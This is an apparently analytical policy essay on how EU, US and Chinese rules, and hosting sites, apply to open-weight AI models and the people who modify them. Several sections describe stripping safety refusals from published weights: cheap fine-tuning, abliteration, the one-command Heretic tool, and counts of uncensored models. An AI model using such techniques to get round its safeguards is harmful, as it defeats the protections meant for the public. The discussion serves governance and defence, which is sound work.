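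A standard estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵

Moonshot trained an earlier, smaller model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Post-training also counts towards the total, so K3.1 Pro very probably qualifies.

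Other capable open models may fall below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably did. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, each of which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so even at full speed the total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴. The computation used to generate private training data also counts, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure. The model's permissive Apache 2.0 licence probably also qualified it for the open-source exemption. If both are true, the Act did not require the malicious fine-tuning tests that OpenAI carried out.

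The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power could matter for open-weight models, since developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.

Designation and the presumption both refer to the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission reads that as a level that changes over time. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but must prove it. The developer of an open-weight model several months behind the best closed ones might succeed with this argument even if the model is dangerous. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking, for example, but newer closed models had already overtaken both. A fixed level of dangerous capability would be a better test of whether a model should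 be available for everyone to download.

Developers cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to their safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of how the developer manages that risk.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a systemic-risk model has to:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods, including adversarial testing;
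- assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

None of these duties has an exception for open weights. Developers must assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, which the guidelines define as starting with the main training run and including all later training by the same developer. If the GLM-5 models count as systemic-risk models, Z.ai would have had to assess GLM-5.3 before publishing it, even though it shared a base model with GLM-5.2. The EU therefore avoids the mistake of applying duties only to new base models, at least when the original developer does the extra training.

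### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, describes one way of meeting these duties. Signatories can show more simply that they comply, and the Commission may reduce a fine if they have kept their commitments. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but has to show how it meets them, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that Mistral, another developer of open-weight models, reportedly committed to the Code.

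The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The developer of such a model must send the Commission's AI Office a report by the time the model reaches the market, with a short extension in some cases. The report covers the risks, the tests and why the developer considers the release acceptable. Safeguards must be robust enough for the planned form of release, and they should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The Code also suggests staged access, including withholding the downloadable weights at first.

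This standard is much more demanding for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. A closed developer can meet it with filters and account checks, but safeguards in published weights have so far failed against determined fine-tuning. To report honestly on a dangerous open-weight model, its developer would have to rely on what the model cannot do even after tampering, or on the strength of society's defences. The Code does not prohibit open release, but a developer that promised safe behaviour based on refusal training alone would have trouble complying.

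Signatories commit to protecting a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This is reasonable, since there is little point in guarding a file that anyone can copy, but it means one company's open release can relax the security duties of others.

The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. A closed developer may find an incident in its own records, while an open developer usually has to wait for a victim, researcher or hosting company to report it. Özcan and colleagues say the Code acknowledges this difficulty and encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

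The Digital Omnibus slightly changed the Code's legal position by removing the Commission's power to formally approve a code and make it generally valid across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The European Union explains that codes have limited legal effect and that signing one does not create a presumption of compliance with the law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

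The Commission could not punish breaches of the duties on general-purpose models during the first year those duties applied. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw or recall it.

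These powers work much better on closed models. If the Commission required a provider to withdraw a closed model, the provider could switch off access in Europe the same day. A provider that had published the weights could do little more than remove its own download page, though a fine could still deter the next release.

The Act requires notice and preparation before release, but it does not make a developer wait for permission. A company could notify the Commission, submit a report and publish the weights before officials had finished reading it. The AI Office encourages developers to cooperate informally during training, which might reveal a problem before release. Still, the lack of a waiting period seems to be the Act's largest gap for irreversible releases.

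Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025. This extension covers Llama 4, released in April 2025, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI published three days after the cut-off. The European Commission doesn't expect developers to retrain these older models where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report a provider they believe has broken its duties. This could be useful with open weights, because these companies can test their own copies of the model and may find faults that the provider missed or left out of its documentation.

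### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Thousands of people fine-tune open models, and the AI Act doesn't state when someone who does so takes on the duties of a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

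Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is 10²⁵. Someone then fine-tunes the model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 10 million tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold is about 2.4 million times this amount. To reach it, the person would have to train on about 24 trillion tokens, more than developers use to train many base models from scratch.

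If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. The computation in the example is about 1/800,000 of the first threshold and 1/8,000 of the second.

Removing refusals through training takes far fewer than ten million tokens, and editing the weights directly takes no training. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and posts it for public download therefore does not become its provider under the compute test.

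This result seems to conflict with the broader principle behind the test. If a modified model complies with 95% of requests about biological weapons and the original complied with 5%, the modified version surely poses a significantly different risk. Since the compute test is only indicative, the Commission or a court could still decide that the modifier is a provider. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes the assessment as case by case. But the European Commission tells companies that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third compute threshold, so a small modifier can reasonably expect the Commission not to treat it as one.

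A simple numerical test has practical advantages. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts can confirm in minutes that it is far below the threshold, whereas measuring a change in systemic risk would take expertise it probably doesn't have. A test based on effects would also cover companies that weaken safeguards by accident, and many of the people who remove them on purpose are anonymous. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the one-third threshold today and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

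The EU could keep most of this simplicity with a narrower rule that leaves the compute test in place for ordinary fine-tuning and adds a separate duty for anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a systemic-risk model and distributes the result. The duty would give hosting sites a clear reason to take such models down, though it would not stop anonymous uploaders.

The compute test also treats identical work differently depending on who does it. When Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, the extra training counted as part of its own model's lifecycle, however little computation it took. If another company had done the same post-training with less than a third of the computation used to train the original model, the guidelines would indicate no new duties for that company, even though the public would have received a model equally capable of hacking.

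A modifier that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must meet the full set of safety duties.

The guidelines place the line where they do because the Commission thinks the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals for a few dollars. The AI Act thus seems to leave this risk mainly with the company that publishes the weights, which must deal with it before release.

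### The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the ban covers general image generators whose providers fail to install reasonable safeguards, as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps.

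Most of the EU AI Act does not normally apply to open-source systems, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that its rules on prohibited practices do. The Act bans supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make prohibited material. It also bans supplying a system that lacks adequate safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification".

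Many cases about open image models will probably depend on how courts interpret that phrase. People often make these models depict a particular person by attaching a small, ready-made adapter. A court could call this a significant modification because it changes how the model behaves, or an insignificant one because a novice can do it in minutes. The second reading fits the purpose of the ban better, since much of the abuse involves these adapters.

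It is also unclear how far the ban applies to bare weights. The ban covers AI systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only a weights file could therefore argue that it is not supplying a system, though one that publishes a ready-to-use image program clearly is.

The law adjusts one duty to the method of release. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, and the regulation's introductory text lists open-source release as a factor to consider. A closed provider could be expected to block the users responsible, while an open one might have to publish a safer version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one.

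Open-source systems also have to follow the Act's rule on marking AI-generated content, even though someone running an open model privately may be able to turn the marks off. Providers have had to include machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026, or since 2 December for systems already on the market in August.

### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for modified copies of their models but did not become law. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before release, a developer would have had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

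These duties extended to derivatives, which included unmodified copies and versions that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A group that spent $200 to remove a model's refusals would have produced a derivative, and the state could have sued the original developer for failing to take reasonable care against the resulting harm. Anyone who fine-tuned a model with more computation than that, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model.

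Supporters of the bill could argue that only the company publishing the weights can prevent such harm, because the people who modify the model may be anonymous or abroad. Open-source developers objected that no one can control what strangers do with a file. The final text partly addressed this objection by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model under their own control. But no company at the time could make safeguards durable in a model whose weights it published, so the duty of care would still have discouraged companies from publishing weights.

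Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments, largely follows SB 53.

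| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Never took effect | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Before release | Tests, safeguards and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Published safety framework and a report on the model | Published safety framework |
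| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Modified copies | Covered by the original developer's duty of care | No such duty | No such duty |

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which includes publishing the weights. Before or at release, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and explain in their framework how they decide whether safeguards are good enough for release. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

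The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft, so that duty ends when the weights are published, as it does under the EU Code. After that, an open developer mainly has to report serious incidents it learns about. California has also set up a way for members of the public to report them, which may be more useful for open models, since outsiders are likely to hear of an incident first.

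California's law probably misses most of today's open-weight models because its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion tokens of training to reach it, whereas Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. Post-training also counts, but it would have to use several times as much computation as the main run to close the gap. A developer could therefore release the open-weight model most capable of hacking without having to report on it to California.

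People who modify existing models are even less likely to be covered. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to train a frontier model, so someone who spends a few dollars fine-tuning a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train does not become a frontier developer.

New York's legislature originally went further than California's. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state now has a general rule requiring developers to keep a dangerous model closed.

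### American federal policy

Federal policy rests on executive action, which a president can reverse. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and commissioned the NTIA study of open weights. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article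 concludes that companies face something close to a licensing system, even though no statute creates one.

Both parts of this policy, testing and export controls, work differently for open weights. The testing framework that the White House showed companies in August leaves out American open-weight models, so their developers are not asked to take part. Export controls work on a closed model because the company can cut off its customers, but they cannot recall published weights. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on exporting model weights exempted those already published, and the administration abandoned the rule that May.

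The exemption may not last. Ten days after the August meeting, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models as they caught up with closed ones.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

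- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

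Requiring a regulator's approval before release would matter most for open-weight models, because releasing weights cannot be undone. The developer would then need worst-case tests to satisfy the regulator.

If a modified copy of an open model causes harm, a court deciding liability would have to determine whether the copy's behaviour was still an unintended action of the original developer's model or the result of the modification. SB 1047 tried to solve this problem. A law that left it unresolved would make cautious companies reluctant to publish model weights and do little to deter careless ones with no assets in the United States. Congress would do better to specify which modifications a developer must anticipate.

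### China

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to organisations that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not cover research and development unless it leads to a public service there.

Özcan and colleagues find that the measures apply to both open and closed models, but focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected dangerous abilities.

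Before launch, the provider of a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. It must also use lawfully obtained training data. After launch, the provider must stop illegal output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, act against users who break the law, and report to the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

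Most of the duties after launch are written for providers that run the model themselves. Moonshot must meet them for its own chatbot, and so must any other Chinese company that offers K3.1 Pro to the public. The measures contain much less about Moonshot's duties when it only uploads the weights and someone abroad downloads them. China's detailed rules on AI services therefore place little direct control on the open release of models with dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

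Guidance from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, affects how companies prepare for these assessments. The committee's 2024 document on the basic security of generative AI services calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. It also calls for companies that build a public service on someone else's base model to use one filed with the authorities. Meeting the first requirement gives little assurance about a downloadable model, since a user can remove the refusals.

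TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework is also guidance and creates no legal duties of its own. Tse and colleagues report that the committee recommends that developers of open-source models work more closely with open-source communities to strengthen the rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and settle who has which security obligations. These recommendations address the particular problems of open weights more directly than the 2023 measures do.

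The Chinese government could still intervene without a new statute. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the China specialist Graham Webster argues that Beijing has legal and other means of stopping a release, so it must have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change this, because the authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people. A hacking threat to Chinese interests seems a more likely reason for a clampdown.

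The 2023 measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in AI. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Chinese developers therefore have few written duties specific to publishing weights, but no assurance that the government will allow the next release.

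## Duties of those who modify, host and deploy open models

Laws in Europe, California and China place most of their duties on the company that trains a model or runs it for the public. But several other parties may handle published weights before anyone uses them, and some can still prevent harm after the developer has lost control.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, held a workshop on this chain with the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2024. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) describes who is in the chain and 15 measures they could take: ten to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it.

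### What each actor can see and stop

The 2024 account puts companies that run open models for others in the same group as application builders. The table lists them separately because the strongest open models are now too large for most people to run on their own machines.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can stop | What it can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Download counts, public derivatives, other people's reports | New downloads from its own page | Test the worst case before release, document the model, take reports, publish warnings |
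| Modifier | Its own training data and the changed model | Publication of its own version | Test again, name the base model, describe the changes, pass on the terms |
| Hosting site | Files, descriptions, accounts, downloads | Listings and further downloads | Act on reports, keep licence terms attached, remove models built for crime |
| Inference company | Customers' accounts, prompts and answers | Single requests and whole accounts | Filter, monitor, ban, replace faulty versions |
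| Application builder | What people do in its product | Features, outputs and users | Choose a suitable model, add filters for its purpose, let users report problems |
| User | Their own use | Their own use | Obey the law, check important answers, report faults |

Srikumar and colleagues use fake sexual images of real people as an example. The developer can screen its training data, the modifier can add filters, the hosting site can act against models tailored to make such images, the application can detect the images, and social networks can limit their spread. Someone who runs a modified model on a laptop avoids the application and the company that would otherwise run the model for them, so only the steps before the download and after the image appears online can help.

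A company that hosts a trillion-parameter model has nearly the same controls as a closed developer, although a customer it bans can use the same weights through another host. Hosts don't always use these controls. None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 blocked Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. Others market the lack of refusals as a feature. Venice.ai commissioned a version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests.

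Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the model in use differs more from the tested one with each generation of derivatives. A company that fine-tunes an already modified model therefore has particular reason to test its own version.

### How many models without refusals are in circulation

Researchers have counted these models in different ways and reached different totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 2%. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original models with their refusals removed, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging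 Face listed over 6,000 models altered by abliteration alone, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration directly edits a model to suppress the internal pattern behind refusal.

These figures are all approximate because 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword, had GPT-5 sort the results, and did not check a sample by hand. A model may also do less than its name suggests. In an earlier study that 10a Labs cites, 8,608 such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, which means that many of them still refused some.

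The growth in these models is clearer than their total number. Until November 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of its internals. A free program called Heretic then reduced the work to one command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Most are still small, and models of three to eight billion parameters, which run on a good laptop, make up 41% of everything 10a Labs found. The count is therefore weak evidence about the large models with the most dangerous skills.

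The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, which implies about 179 million in total. Download counts are a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that automated software inflates them by fetching the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of people adds only one download.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend these models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad ends. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, a tool that downloads and runs a model with one command, while only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Removing a model from Hugging Face would therefore leave many of these applications working.

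### Licence restrictions after re-uploading

Some developers forbid harmful uses in a licence or a separate policy. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that 85.0% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face stated a licence, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use. Less popular models state a licence less often. Hassan (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, reports that 65.0% of all models on the site have no recognisable licence tag.

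Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, audited 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories to see whether restrictions survive as people modify and re-upload models. They found that the evidence of a restriction has a half-life of 1.31 steps, where each step is one model made from another:

share remaining after n steps = 0.5^(n / 1.31)

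Under this formula, 59% remains after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Beyond seven steps, there is too little public evidence to determine which restrictions apply to at least 80% of models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that only 7% of downloads go to models that have been modified two or more times. Evidence lost early in the chain matters more, since nearly two-thirds of it is gone by the second step. A missing notice doesn't necessarily cancel the legal terms, but the next company in the chain may not know they exist. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) finds that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application violate the model's licence.

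Restrictions disappear because they carry over only if each uploader chooses to restate them. A hosting site could prevent some of this loss by automatically copying the base model's terms, at least when the uploader names that model.

Terms that survive are still hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are sceptical of terms that sit behind a link and that the user never had to accept. It is also doubtful whether copyright, on which most licences rest, covers weights. The release described in *Apertus 1.5* addresses the first problem by recording each downloader's agreement to a use policy before the download starts. But the model is published under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a downloader can pass it on to people who have never seen the policy. Chae and colleagues think the rights this licence grants are too broad to allow limits on use.

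### What hosting sites remove

Hugging Face has a content policy, but it doesn't seem to delete models just because their refusals have been removed, since it lists thousands whose names advertise the removal. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts 1,916 models, 16.5% of its total, as flagged under that policy because their pages carry the label "Not-For-All-Audiences". Uploaders can add this label themselves, so the figure probably overstates how much the site has checked. Labelled models also remain available.

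There are reasons not to delete all such models. Security researchers use them, and police can use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Michigan Public that without them, a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable. He is working to keep his tool available if sites start removing the models it produces.

Removing models from a hosting site has limited effect. The account Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of those 10a Labs found. The account and its models later disappeared from Hugging Face, though 10a Labs doesn't say whether the site or the owner removed them, and it reports that copies persist elsewhere. Three accounts, including Triangle104, had made 52% of the compressed copies, so a site would achieve more by acting against them than by pursuing more than 1,000 people who remove refusals from models. But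 others could soon compress the most popular models again.

Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hosting sites set up a structured process for handling reports and say which licences they will enforce. They also consider reviewing models before upload, but this would slow developers who release frequent small changes and might turn the site from a neutral platform into a publisher. Reviewing every upload also looks impractical, because Casper and colleagues say that sites already struggle to find models that break their rules.

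A hosting site could feasibly check every version of only the few models that government testers have found dangerous, and leave the other two million repositories to its ordinary complaints process. GLM-5.3, for example, had only 40 listed derivatives on Hugging Face.

Much less is known about removals on ModelScope, the Chinese site run by Alibaba. 10a Labs left it out of its count, so its figures can't be used to tell whether models that disappear from Hugging Face reappear there. Guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee covers open-source communities, but it isn't evidence of what ModelScope deletes. Both sites could make their practice easier to judge by publishing how many models they remove and why, which is one of the 15 measures from 2024.

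### Tracing a derivative to its source

If an uploader hides where a model came from, investigators can look for a mark that the developer put in the weights or compare the weights with those of known models.

A developer can mark a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, or by adding a faint pattern to its weights. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) distinguishes between recognising a model and recognising its text. An investigator with access to the model needs only one prompt that reveals the mark. A mark for text has to appear in as many different answers as possible, because the investigator may have only a single email.

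In 2024 Srikumar and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to build a text watermark into a language model's weights. Researchers have since done it, but Casper and colleagues report that compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning (cutting out parts of the network) can all make current text marks undetectable. These are the usual ways of modifying an open model. *OpenStamp* (2026) puts the mark in the layer that turns the model's internal activity into scores for the next token. It resists fine-tuning and rewording better than earlier methods, but doesn't yet offer detection with statistical guarantees. An accusation based on such a mark would therefore need other evidence.

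A statistical test on the weights can show whether two models share an origin, with no preparation by the developer. It works because models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, while fine-tuning usually changes the original weights only a little. Each test takes little computation, and a hosting site can limit the number by checking new models only against well-known base models. If 1,000 models arrive each day and the site checks each against 500 base models, it needs 500,000 tests a day, whereas comparing all 2.1 million repositories with one another would take about 2.3 trillion. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the daily tests would wrongly link about 50 pairs, so a person should check a match before the site acts on it.

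The method works best for ordinary fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say it can't yet properly handle models merged from several others, or distillation, which copies a model's answers but not its weights. Someone can also deliberately disguise the weights. The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though a careful offender can avoid it. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting hosting sites to adopt them. Even a perfect match identifies only the model, and investigators would still need to find out who changed it and who used it.

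### Why fixes do not reach existing copies

A developer that releases open weights cannot send a security update to every downloaded copy, as a phone maker can to every phone that connects to its servers. Nobody has a complete list of the people to warn, because companies and cloud services store their own copies and may never return to the public download page.

A fix usually means new weights, so the people who fine-tuned or compressed the old version have to redo their work. Suppose half of the modifiers adopt a fix, half of the people who compress the modified models then update, and half of the application builders install the result. Only one in eight applications would get the fix, even if nobody refused it on principle.

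Inference companies can do much better, since one replacement on their servers reaches all their customers. It would be reasonable to expect them to follow a developer's warnings and withdraw faulty versions by a set date. A hosting site can show the warning on the page of every derivative that names its base model, which is another reason to keep records of base models accurate.

### Who is responsible when a modified model causes harm

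Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm. A person who commits a crime with a model is clearly to blame, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

The original developer is usually the easiest party to identify and often the richest. It chose to publish, and it could have tested what others might do with the weights. Making it pay for the harm would give it a strong reason to run worst-case tests and keep dangerous models closed. But it could discourage useful releases, because a developer that gives a model away receives little of the benefit. Suppose a model produces benefits worth 100, of which the developer gets 5, and an expected harm of 20. Publishing it is worth 80 to society, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose 15.

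The law could instead hold the developer liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. If that care costs 2, the developer gains 3 and publishes. This rule is weak because the developer still gains 3 when the expected harm is 200, far more than the benefits. Reasonable care therefore has to include the decision to publish, as well as the tests before it.

Modifiers are the strongest candidates to be held responsible for what they change, especially if they remove safeguards on purpose. The EU's compute threshold leaves most companies that modify models without a provider's duties, but liability would encourage them to test their own versions. It would do little to deter anonymous uploaders, and might encourage more people to upload anonymously. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers making the original developer police modifiers, for instance by refusing access to anyone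 who has broken the rules before, or by using contracts that make the modifier pay any fine. These measures suit fine-tuning on the developer's own servers but are of little use when a model can be downloaded publicly, because the developer may never learn who modified it.

Deployers know what the model is for and who uses it, and many have insurance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that commercial distributors of open-weight models should bear a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harm. It cites the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product but excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If deployers had to pay for harm, they would demand test results and a clear history for each model, and modifiers would have a reason to provide them. However, small firms might switch to closed services to avoid the risk.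 The rule also would not help when a criminal runs the model privately, because there is no deployer to sue.

Responsibility should probably depend on who could have prevented the particular harm. Srikumar and colleagues separate reckless use from deliberate misuse, and different people should be responsible for each. If a company fine-tunes a school tutor without retesting it and the tutor helps a pupil commit fraud, the company should be responsible, because neither the pupil nor the original developer could have tested that version. An inference company that ignores obvious attacks in its records should share the blame for them. The hardest case is an anonymous modifier whose model helps a stranger attack a hospital. The original developer's liability should then depend on whether its tests found the dangerous skill, or would have found it if run properly. A victim would first have to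 prove which model the attacker used.
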